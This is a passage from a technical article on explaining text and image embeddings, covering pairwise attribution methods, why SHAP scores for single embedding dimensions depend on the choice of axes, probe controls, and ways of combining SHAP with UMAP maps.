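The first model matches the words sensibly and the second doesn't, but you can't tell them apart from single-word SHAP scores. If SHAP treats the second text as fixed, both words of the first text get 0.4 in both models. If all four words are players, SHAP splits each pair's contribution equally between its two words, so every word gets 0.2 in both models.

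### Methods that score pairs

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs. For each coordinate *k* of the embedding, BiLRP traces credit back to the features of both inputs. It then multiplies the credit of every feature *i* in the first input by that of every feature *j* in the second and adds up the results over all coordinates:

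$$R_{ij}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}_i\bigl(f_k(x)\bigr)\,\mathrm{LRP}_j\bigl(f_k(x')\bigr)$$

Inputs with *d* features produce *d*² scores, which is far too many to read for images. When *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used BiLRP to study image encoders, it therefore combined pixels into patches and left out scores near zero. Researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

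Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients in a similar way. A Siamese encoder embeds two inputs with the same network and compares the results, as sentence-embedding models do. If *a* and *b* are now the two inputs and *r*<sub>a</sub> and *r*<sub>b</sub> their baselines, the score of a pair of features is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,\bigl(J_a^{\top}J_b\bigr)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

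Each matrix *J* records how sensitive the embedding's coordinates are to each input feature, averaged along the straight path from baseline to input. Summing the scores for each pair of tokens gives a token-by-token table. In one example, the table correctly links "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other, and "coffee" to "coffee".

The scores add up to the similarity only if the baseline has zero similarity to everything, which isn't true of ordinary models. Möller and colleagues therefore subtract the baseline's embedding from every other embedding, replace cosine similarity with a plain inner product, and fine-tune the model. So the method can't explain an off-the-shelf model such as all-minilm.

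They describe the loss in accuracy as modest. The best adjusted model's similarity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the standard version. But both figures use cosine similarity, while the attributions explain the inner product. With the inner product, the adjusted model's correlation was 0.826.

Möller and colleagues also found that the few highest scores in such a table can mislead. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the largest 5% of token-pair scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. To get it below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the token pairs. Many of the scores are negative, so many small mismatches can largely cancel a few strong matches.

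### Pairs of words and image patches

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use game theory to score pairs. Their method, FIxLIP, explains the similarity that a model such as CLIP gives to an image and a caption. The players are the image patches and the caption's tokens, and the payoff is the similarity when only some of them are present. FIxLIP fits this formula to the payoffs *v*(*M*) of many random sets *M*:

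$$v(M)\approx e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

KernelSHAP's formula has only the first two parts. The new terms *e*<sub>ij</sub> give each pair its own score.

Banzhaf values average a player's contributions over all groups, counting every group equally, whereas Shapley values average over orders of arrival. In the weighted version, the user sets the probability *p* that each player is present. Setting *p* to 0.7 gives more weight to images and captions that are mostly intact, which are closer to the training data. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not add up to the output.

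Users can still turn the pair scores into single scores by adding *p* times the sum of a player's pair scores to its own score *e*<sub>i</sub>. With *p* = 0.5, every word in the "coffee" tables gets 0.2 in both models, so the single scores again don't show the matches.

Because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, FIxLIP can reuse each embedding in many comparisons. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions takes 2,000 encoder runs and gives a million similarities. FIxLIP needs many similarities because 196 image patches and 30 caption tokens form 25,425 pairs.

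Baniecki and colleagues tested the scores with images made of four photographs and captions that named one to four of the objects. A word's pairs should have positive scores with patches of its own object and negative scores with the others. These are the shares of the total score, ignoring signs, that had the right sign:

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for single players | 0.70 | 0.37 |
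| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with Banzhaf interactions, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP, which scores only word–patch pairs | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Single scores can't record which word goes with which patch, so they were bound to do badly with several objects. The result confirms on a real model what the "coffee" tables show, but it isn't a fair comparison of the methods. It also gives no reason to prefer Banzhaf to Shapley interactions on accuracy. The Banzhaf version's advantages are its speed and the control that *p* provides.

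Pair scores can reveal a correct match made for the wrong reason. For one photograph, the strongest pair was "doll" in the caption and a patch showing the word "dollar".

### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings as a tool for explaining something else, namely which parts of a supplied document support a particular word in a language model's answer.

Its players and payoff differ from those of ordinary SHAP, because a nearest-neighbour search takes the place of the model's output:

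| | Ordinary SHAP | TokenShapley |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Features of the input | Tokens of the document, each stored with a vector for the text just before it |
| Payoff | The model's output | 1 if the nearest stored vectors predict the word in the answer, 0 otherwise |
| When a player is missing | The program replaces it and runs the model again | The search skips its entry |

To explain a word, TokenShapley computes a vector for the question and the part of the answer before that word. It then finds the most similar stored vectors and predicts the next word by a vote among the tokens stored with them. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used only the single most similar vector.

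Suppose the answer contains "220" and the three nearest entries, in order, hold "220", "195" and "220". A set of entries has a payoff of 1 if its nearest member holds "220" and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The second entry's value is negative because adding it to a set that contains only the third lowers the payoff from 1 to 0. Specialized algorithms can compute such values exactly without trying every set.

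The payoff doesn't measure whether the model would have written "220" without those tokens. Skipping an entry also leaves the other stored vectors unchanged, even if the text they represent included the missing token.

Xiao and colleagues tested TokenShapley on five datasets. The figures are for Llama-3, except on Natural Questions, where the results don't specify a model:

| Dataset | Measure | TokenShapley | Best rival tested |
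|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum (1,319 examples) | Correct source passage | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| Verifiability-Granular (197) | Correct source passage | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| KV Retrieval (500) | Correct entry in a list | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions (1,000) | F1 score for the top five sentences | 0.417 | 0.412 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (1,000) | Drop in the answer's log-probability without the chosen sentences | 1.01 | 1.38 |

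TokenShapley's large leads are on the first two datasets, where the main competing method compares hidden vectors directly. Xiao and colleagues reimplemented that method, and their version scored lower than the published results. With the Mistral model on QuoteSum, for instance, TokenShapley leads the reimplementation by 11.5 percentage points but the published figure by only 2.3.

On the last three datasets, the best alternative to TokenShapley was ContextCite, which removes random sentences and measures how the answer's probability changes. TokenShapley was at most slightly better on two of these datasets and clearly worse on CNN/Daily Mail, the only one used to measure an effect on the model.

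Trinh and colleagues found a similar weakness in their outside test. They measured the rank correlation between the effects predicted by each method's scores and the actual effects of removing different parts of the context, with 1 being a perfect match. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, TokenShapley scored 0.11 or 0.12, while the other three methods scored between 0.71 and 0.87. Trinh and colleagues note that this measure favours methods based on removing text. But finding out what the model relied on requires that kind of test, so TokenShapley is better suited to finding passages that support an answer than to explaining how the model produced it.

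### From attributions to the space

Except for TokenShapley, these methods identify the inputs that change a chosen number, such as a similarity or a probe's score. They reveal little about how the embedding space is organised. For example, a label-free attribution with a fixed baseline depends only on the embeddings of one text and its altered versions, so the embeddings of all other texts could move without changing the attribution.

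Contrastive attributions depend on the corpus and the foil only through the average embedding of each. Suppose one corpus has length-1 embeddings that form two equal clusters on opposite sides of a ring, and another has embeddings spread evenly around the same ring. The two corpora have the same average, so with the same foil, each word gets the same score whichever corpus is used. Telling the two arrangements apart requires comparing the corpus embeddings with one another.

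## What does a SHAP score for one embedding dimension mean?

The film-review tutorial from Machine Learning Mastery applies SHAP to the probe, not to all-minilm. Someone could produce the same chart from the embeddings and labels alone, without knowing that the embeddings came from a language model.

Dimension 208 may therefore be the primary signal for negative reviews in the probe or the vectors, but the chart is not evidence of how all-minilm works. Calling the dimension "negative" also depends on an arbitrary sign. Every dimension in a linear probe pushes some reviews towards "negative" and others towards "positive", so dimension 208 and dimension 139, the supposed driver for positive reviews, are each as much a signal for positive reviews as for negative ones. They differ only in the sign of their weights. If we multiplied dimension 208 by −1 in every embedding and retrained the probe,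 it would become a "positive" dimension, but no prediction or SHAP value would change.

### Rotating the embeddings

A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the choice of axes. Suppose someone rotates all the embeddings together before training the probe. A rotation multiplies each embedding by a matrix *Q* for which *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q* is the identity, so it preserves every inner product:

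$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv)=u^\top Q^\top Q\,v=u\cdot v$$

Lengths, distances and cosine similarities depend only on inner products, so they stay the same. A search for similar reviews returns the same results, and UMAP builds the same graph if it uses an exact neighbour search.

The probe's predictions don't change either. If the original probe has weights *w*, the weights *Qw* give each rotated embedding the same log-odds. Training will find *Qw* because the tutorial uses scikit-learn's default logistic regression, which balances the fit to the labels against the sum of the squared weights. Rotation leaves that sum unchanged, as *Do Words Matter?* (2026) shows algebraically for the same kind of penalty, so the accuracy is still 77%.

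But the SHAP values do change. For a linear probe, each is the dimension's weight multiplied by the distance of its value from the average. Here is an illustration with two dimensions:

| Rotation | Weights | Embedding minus average | SHAP values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 90° | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

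The 45-degree rotation splits the score equally between the two dimensions, and the 90-degree rotation moves all of it to the dimension that had none. With 384 dimensions, one rotation would put the probe's entire weight on a single dimension, so the chart would have one bar. Another would make all 384 weights the same size.

Rotating the embeddings can change the ranking of the dimensions and how many of them seem to matter, but it doesn't change the total score. The probe's direction rotates with the embeddings, so its angle to each of them stays the same.

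This is not an error in SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi list a property called affine scale invariance, under which a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) shows that a related measure is unchanged by any invertible transformation of each variable separately. Rotation instead makes every new dimension a mixture of the old ones, so SHAP is dividing the score among different features. There is little reason to mix temperature and humidity this way, because those columns already have meanings, but the columns of an embedding have meanings only if training gave them some.

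Some probes do depend on the axes. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, would be 2 before the 45-degree rotation and 2.83 after it. Ng proves in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that with this penalty, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. This helps when the irrelevant information is in separate dimensions from the relevant information. An ordinary squared penalty also depends on the axes if each dimension is divided by its standard deviation before training. The tutorial uses neither an L1 penalty nor this scaling.

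### Does training make some coordinates special?

The strongest objection to the rotation argument is that training may have given meaning to all-minilm's particular axes. There is good evidence that training affects some coordinates differently from others.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied the residual stream, the running total that each transformer block reads from and adds to. In theory, its coordinates should be arbitrary, because one could rotate the total and undo the rotation in the surrounding matrices without changing the output. A feature would then usually spread across many coordinates. But in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values.

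They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in a vector are much larger than the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. A vector of 384 numbers, with one 20 and the rest 1 or −1, has a kurtosis of about 100, for example. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same vectors at random. The extreme values were therefore a property of the model's own axes.

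Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation steps and rounding errors as the main cause. They also trained models with random rotations built in, which removed the extreme values from the running total without harming performance. This showed that transformers don't need special coordinates in the running total. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

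Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. This is strong evidence about the cause, though it comes from one small model.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam depends on the basis because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside the attention components. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%.

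*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows that even a small rotation of the data can change the kind of boundary that Adam learns. The rotation argument therefore may not hold for a neural-network probe trained with Adam, though it does hold for the tutorial's logistic regression, which has a single best solution.

### Large coordinates and meaningful ones

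A dimension can stand out because its values are large, even if it represents nothing interesting. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined the 768-dimensional token vectors of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. After they removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones.

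They then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. This mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Standardising every dimension brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity, so the dominant dimensions had been hiding useful information in the others.

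Sentence-embedding models seem to have less of this problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured the share of total variance in the most variable dimension for 19 models. GPT-2's share was 41%, but ten models had shares below 1%, and the group sizes imply that all-MiniLM-L6 is one of them. If variance were spread equally across 384 dimensions, each would have 0.26%. Extreme coordinates like GPT-2's are therefore unlikely to explain dimension 208's high rank.

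*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) reports that six embedding models lost less than 10% of their performance on search and classification when half the dimensions were removed at random. One of the six, Paraphrase-MiniLM, has 384 dimensions, like all-minilm. Removing any one of them changed its average classification score by only about 0.001, and the score rose for 182 of them. These averages could hide a dimension that matters only for sentiment, but they make it less likely that the model stores each property in its own dimension.

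*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found even more redundancy in two larger models, whose classification performance barely fell with only the first eight dimensions. But E5-large lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to 128 dimensions, so redundancy varies by model.

Some models are trained so that the order of their dimensions matters. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding use Matryoshka training, which makes the first part of an embedding useful without the rest. Rotating the whole space would destroy this property. But rotating only the first 64 dimensions among themselves would leave that block just as useful for comparing texts, so Matryoshka training gives no reason to assign a meaning to any single dimension within it.

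Some individual dimensions may be meaningful. For example, *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers* describes unusual behaviour in dimension 275 of one model. But even a meaningful dimension would have an arbitrary number and sign, because Adam treats all dimensions alike before training begins. Retraining could put the same property in dimension 12 with the opposite sign.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) goes further and reports that the internal vectors of separately trained transformers differ by essentially a random rotation. This would make any dimension number meaningless outside one trained model. The work covers only small models, up to Pythia-70m, and a completely random rotation is hard to reconcile with Adam's bias toward certain axes. The rotation argument doesn't depend on McCann's result, but it would matter more in practice if the result holds up.

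### What would justify naming a dimension?

Before calling dimension 208 a "negative sentiment" dimension, someone would have to show that it separates positive from negative reviews on its own. The test needs new reviews because the tutorial picked this dimension out of 384. With 400 reviews in each class, the standard error of the difference between the class averages is about 0.07 standard deviations. Even if all 384 dimensions were independent noise, the largest difference would be around 0.2 standard deviations.

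Next, dimension 208 has to separate the classes better than arbitrary axes do. To test this, one could rotate the embeddings at random many times, each time choosing the best dimension on the training reviews and testing it on the new ones. If these dimensions usually separate the classes as well as dimension 208 does, dimension 208 is not special.

A dimension's name also has to be specific. A dimension named "sentiment" should track sentiment in product reviews and letters as well as film reviews, and shouldn't vary as much with genre, length or punctuation. Reading the texts with the highest and lowest values would help to find such alternative explanations. Passing all these tests would show only that the vectors carry the information. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

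### How stable is the ranking?

The tutorial's probe has 384 weights and only 800 training reviews, or about two per weight. Correlated dimensions make individual weights harder to estimate, because raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions. In an ordinary linear regression with no penalty, if two dimensions have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, the data determine the sum of their weights more than four times as precisely as the difference. The probe's predictions could therefore be quite stable from one training sample to the next while the two dimensions changed rank.

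Correlation between features affects the tutorial's chart only through the weights, because SHAP's linear explainer uses the interventional value function by default. The conditional value function would instead spread credit between correlated features.

The squared-weight penalty limits these swings, but it is strong enough here that the weights reflect the penalty as well as the labels. In scikit-learn's default version, the penalty adds 1 to the curvature of the loss in every direction. The reviews add at most 800 × 0.25 × the variance in that direction. Because the embeddings have length 1, that variance averages at most 1/384, so the reviews add no more than 0.52 on average, about half as much as the penalty.

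It doesn't make the ranking reliable, though. When the penalty is very strong, the weights are roughly proportional to the gaps between the class averages. Take the simplified model used earlier to explain the mixed map, with 384 independent dimensions of equal variance. A probe of this kind would reach 77% accuracy if the class centres were about 1.85 standard deviations apart. If that gap lies along an arbitrary direction, each dimension's share is typically 0.094 standard deviations, not much more than the sampling error of 0.07. Only about six of the top twenty dimensions would rank that high again in a fresh sample of 800 reviews.

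Real embeddings have correlated dimensions with unequal variances, so the number for the tutorial could be higher or lower. A bootstrap would give a better idea:

1. Draw 800 reviews from the training set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Train the probe on their existing embeddings.
3. Compute the SHAP ranking on the same 200 test reviews, with the same background data as before.
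4. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the range of ranks for each dimension, and how often its weight changes sign.

The bootstrap takes little computing because all-minilm doesn't need to run again. If dimensions 208 and 317 often swap places across resamples, it would be better to report a tie. The bootstrap somewhat overstates how stable the ranking is, because every resample comes from the same 800 reviews, and chance patterns in those reviews may have put dimension 208 at the top. Training on a new set of reviews is a stricter test, and the IMDB dataset has thousands more.

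A stable SHAP ranking doesn't make a dimension meaningful. With enough reviews, the ranking would also become stable under any rotation of the embeddings, but the top dimensions would be different mixtures of the original ones.

### What the probe's accuracy shows

All these scores explain a probe, so they also depend on whether the probe uses information in the embeddings or has just memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

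| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network is nearly as good at learning random labels, so we can infer much less about ELMo from its accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps the probe predict part of speech.

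Other researchers have criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new probe scored 74.48% on a control task. That would make it the least selective probe tested, but another test had shown the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone.

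These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a universal score. A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal vector into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with vectors from earlier positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among vectors at the same position left position as the only useful signal. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average for the two models tested.

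The film-review probe needs a different control from Hewitt and Liang's, because each review usually appears only once. If every review had a random label, memorising the training labels couldn't help on new reviews, and the expected test accuracy would be 50%. The probe's 77% accuracy on unseen reviews is therefore evidence that it isn't just memorising. Its training accuracy would be much weaker evidence because, by a standard counting formula, a flat boundary in 384 dimensions has about a 14% chance of perfectly separating 800 points with random labels.

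The probe could still rely on a shortcut, such as recognising films that most people disliked. Testing it on films absent from the training set would check for this. Training a probe on random labels would also help check the SHAP chart, since the resulting chart would still have twenty neatly coloured rows and a "most important" dimension.

### Attribution to learned directions

If single dimensions are the wrong units, SHAP can divide the probe's score among better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of them:

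$$x=b+\sum_k a_k d_k+r$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, *d*<sub>k</sub> is a direction in the dictionary, *a*<sub>k</sub> says how strongly the direction is present, and *r* is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most of the *a*<sub>k</sub> are zero for any one text. With the linear formula, the SHAP value of direction *k* is

$$\phi_k=(w\cdot d_k)\,(a_k-\text{mean}_k)$$

and the remainder gets its own share, *w* · (*r* − mean *r*). If the embeddings, the probe and the dictionary all rotate together, *w* · *d*<sub>k</sub> stays the same, and so do the SHAP values. This repairs the rotation problem. It can also make the result easier to read, because one can look at the texts in which a direction is strongest and try to name it.

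But the SHAP values now depend on the dictionary. As an illustration, let the probe's weights be (2, 0) and the embedding be (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. Each of these dictionaries reproduces the embedding exactly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.86 and 1.14 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2 |

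The total is 2 in every case, but which directions get credit depends on the dictionary. The last dictionary is the sparsest for this embedding, though another might be sparser across a whole collection. An autoencoder's dictionary depends on its size, the training texts and how strongly training favours sparsity, so it makes sense to train several autoencoders and look for directions that recur.

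There is some evidence that the directions are less arbitrary than the coordinates. McCann reports that a dictionary learned from one transformer works on a separately trained one after a single rotation, which can be calculated from one batch of vectors. If so, the models share directions even though their coordinates don't match. Two autoencoders trained on the same model could still find different dictionaries.

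The remainder also needs checking, because an autoencoder can reproduce most of an embedding and still lose the information the probe uses. In the simplified model of the mixed map, sentiment added 2.2 to an average squared distance of about 770 between reviews of opposite classes, or 0.3%. An autoencoder could reproduce 95% of the variance in such embeddings and miss sentiment entirely. Most of the probe's score would then come from the remainder, which a chart of only the named directions would omit.

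## What is gained by combining SHAP with UMAP?

There are two ways to combine SHAP and UMAP. One is to make a UMAP map first, then use SHAP or a similar method to find which features account for its clusters or for the position of a point. The other is to compute SHAP values first, one per feature for each case, and then use UMAP to map the cases by those values. Cases then lie close together when their features contribute to the model's output in similar ways.

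Either combination can suggest what distinguishes one group of cases from another. Neither corrects the map's distortions, and both make it easy to mistake a description of groups for evidence that they exist.

### ClusterShapley

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2021), in *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values*, introduced ClusterShapley, which explains the clusters that someone sees on a map:

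1. Make a map with UMAP, t-SNE or another method.
2. Mark the clusters on it, by drawing around them with a mouse or by running a clustering program.
3. Copy the cluster labels back to the original data and average the features of each cluster's members to find its centre.
4. Measure the distance from each case to every centre, and divide each distance by the sum of them all.
5. Use KernelSHAP to divide the results among the features, for a fifth of the cases. The other cases serve as the background data.

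If *c*<sub>k</sub> is the centre of cluster *k*, the number that KernelSHAP explains is

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\lVert x-c_k\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert x-c_j\rVert}$$

Marcílio-Jr and Eler call these numbers probabilities, but a lower number means the case is closer to the cluster. A case at distances 1, 3 and 6 from three centres gets 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, because each distance is divided by their sum. A negative SHAP value can therefore mean that the feature moves the case closer to the cluster or farther from other clusters. If the distance of 6 grew to 16, the first number would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, although the case would be no closer to the first centre.

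ClusterShapley takes only the cluster labels from the map. It calculates the distances in step 4 from the original features, so it can't show why UMAP placed the dots where it did. If UMAP had split one group in two, ClusterShapley would find two centres close together and still return a value for every feature. When the data already has labels, the algorithm doesn't use the map at all, and the SHAP values would be the same for any map of that data. *Interpretation and Hierarchical methods for Dimensionality Reduction*, a later summary by the same researchers, says that low values indicate closeness on the map, which doesn't match the published algorithm.

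The method is more useful for quickly describing groups. On a t-SNE map of 1,599 red wines, Marcílio-Jr and Eler outlined a cluster that lay apart from the rest, and ClusterShapley highlighted its high levels of chlorides and sulphates. They concluded that these were the salty wines. They also applied the method to a UMAP map of 574 research papers described by 18,694 terms. The top terms for each field made sense, such as "program" for logic programming.

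Some results may depend on units of measurement. On a map of liver patients, the same three enzymes ranked highest in all six hand-drawn clusters, possibly because plain distance gives most weight to features with a wide numerical range. Rescaling the features would show whether the enzymes still rank highest. Speed is another limit, since processing the research papers took between 18 and 28 minutes, depending on the number of clusters.

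### Explaining the position of a dot

SHAP can explain a dot's position only if it has a function that turns features into map coordinates. Parametric UMAP and some other neural networks provide one, but ordinary UMAP doesn't.

In *Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space*, Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder to map 1,310 Titanic passengers, then applied KernelSHAP to both coordinates. Each feature gets a horizontal and a vertical value, which together form an arrow. A passenger's arrows, laid end to end, lead from the position of an average passenger to that passenger's. Bodria and colleagues also say that moving a feature to the other side of its average reverses its arrow, which is true of a linear map but not of neural networks in general.

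Glass Box UMAP, which the research company Arcadia Science released in 2025, avoids SHAP's sampling by restricting the network. Glass Box UMAP's *Methodology* describes a parametric UMAP network with two special properties. Its layers have no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its output. Its activation function multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by another constant. For any one input, every step is therefore multiplication by fixed numbers, and the whole network acts as a single matrix *J*(*x*), the Jacobian:

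$$f(x)=J(x)\,x,\qquad C_{ij}=J_{ij}(x)\,x_j$$

*C*<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution of feature *j* to map coordinate *i*. If the first row of the matrix is (2, −1) and the input is (3, 1), the features contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1 to the horizontal coordinate, which is their sum, 5. The matrix can differ between inputs, so the network can produce a curved map.

Arcadia Science's *From black box to glass box* (2025) applies the method to bone-marrow cells of 12 types, using 50 principal components computed from 2,000 genes. Among the normoblasts, a type of immature red blood cell, the gene HBD contributed most to the dots' positions in one region of the map, and HBB contributed most in another. Many genes whose activity differed between cell types contributed little to the positions, although biologists often use such genes to interpret UMAP maps.

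### How exact is "exact"?

Arcadia Science calls the contributions exact. They added up to the coordinates to within 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, about the computer's rounding error, but many other ways of dividing the same totals would also add up.

The division assumes a baseline of zero. In the bone-marrow data, zero is the average cell, because the program subtracts the averages before passing the data to the network. With uncentred word counts, zero would be a document with no words. The network always puts the zero input at the map's origin, so the contributions explain a dot's displacement from there. Subtracting one dot's contributions from the other's is a better way to find out why two dots are far apart.

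The contributions also aren't always Shapley values. The earlier model, which outputs the smaller of two features, is an example. A network without biases can compute this function. For an input of (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, its Jacobian at the input is (0, 1), so the second feature gets all the credit, whereas the Shapley values are 0.5 each. The results differ because the methods divide the total by different rules. Both are exact here, so the difference doesn't come from the approximation error that, according to the documentation, SHAP has and Glass Box UMAP avoids.

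The code that Arcadia Science published with its article raises another problem in how it computes the Jacobian. The network has four normalisation layers, which subtract the average of their inputs and divide by their spread. The code treats that spread as a constant, although it changes with the input.

The effect is easier to see in a simpler function, the first feature divided by the length of the whole vector. For the input (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. If the length is held at 5, the first feature gets a slope of 0.2 and a contribution of 0.6, while the second gets zero for both. The true slopes are 0.128 and −0.096, so raising the second feature would lower the output. Multiplied by the inputs, these slopes give 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero.

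The published network behaves in much the same way. It normalises the output of its first layer, so moving a cell twice as far from the average in the same direction leaves its dot where it was. The contributions still add up to the dot's position, but they don't predict how the dot would move if a gene became more active.

Finally, the contributions explain one trained map, and another training run can produce a different map. Arcadia Science trained 16 networks from different random starts and averaged the size of each gene's contribution. Its charts show the standard error of that average. With 16 runs, a single run typically differs from the average by four times the standard error, and this larger figure is more relevant to someone looking at one map.

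Glass Box UMAP's *Comparison to UMAP* tests how closely the method's maps resemble ordinary UMAP maps. For each of nine datasets, the developers ran both methods ten times and compared all 100 pairs of maps, using only the shorter distances. For eight of the datasets, the closest pair looked very similar. The least similar pairs had different layouts, which the developers attribute to ordinary variation between runs. They could have tested this by also comparing ordinary UMAP maps with each other. The best of 100 pairs is also a generous standard, and a typical pair would be more informative.

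The exception was the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which Glass Box UMAP failed to unroll with its default settings. This may be partly because the network has no biases, so points on a straight line out from the centre must stay on one straight line on the map. Such a line crosses several layers of the roll, at points that are far apart along the sheet. The developers advise checking the maps against ordinary UMAP. Even when the two maps look alike, the contributions apply only to the Glass Box map.

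For model embeddings, the features would be single dimensions, such as dimension 208, so the contributions would depend on the choice of axes, as the probe's SHAP values do.

### Maps of SHAP values

Cooper and colleagues introduced the other combination in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery* (2021), a study of COVID-19 symptoms. According to Ortom's *Making useful clusters using SHAP values* (2022), the model predicted whether a person was infected. It was an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. Cooper and colleagues computed SHAP values for each person, mapped them with UMAP and grouped them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clusters. According to *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning*, the groups were better separated and easier to interpret than groups based on the raw data.

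Lin and Fukuyama (2025) tested the idea on simulated data in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*. A UMAP map of the raw data showed no meaningful clusters, but the SHAP values fell into groups that matched the three classes. One class also contained two subgroups that the class labels alone would not have revealed. In one, the first feature was positive and the second negative, while in the other the signs were reversed.

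SHAP values give clearer clusters because they put all the features in the same units, such as log-odds, and shrink those the model hardly uses. Suppose only one of 100 features predicts the outcome. On a map of the standardised data, the other 99 account for most of the distance between any two cases. If the model ignores them, their SHAP values are zero and only the useful feature affects the distance.

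This clarity comes partly from the definition of SHAP values, which add up to a case's prediction minus the base value. Cases with very different predictions must therefore have different SHAP values. Even a model that has memorised random labels would give different SHAP values to training cases from different classes, so the SHAP values should come from cases that the model wasn't trained on.

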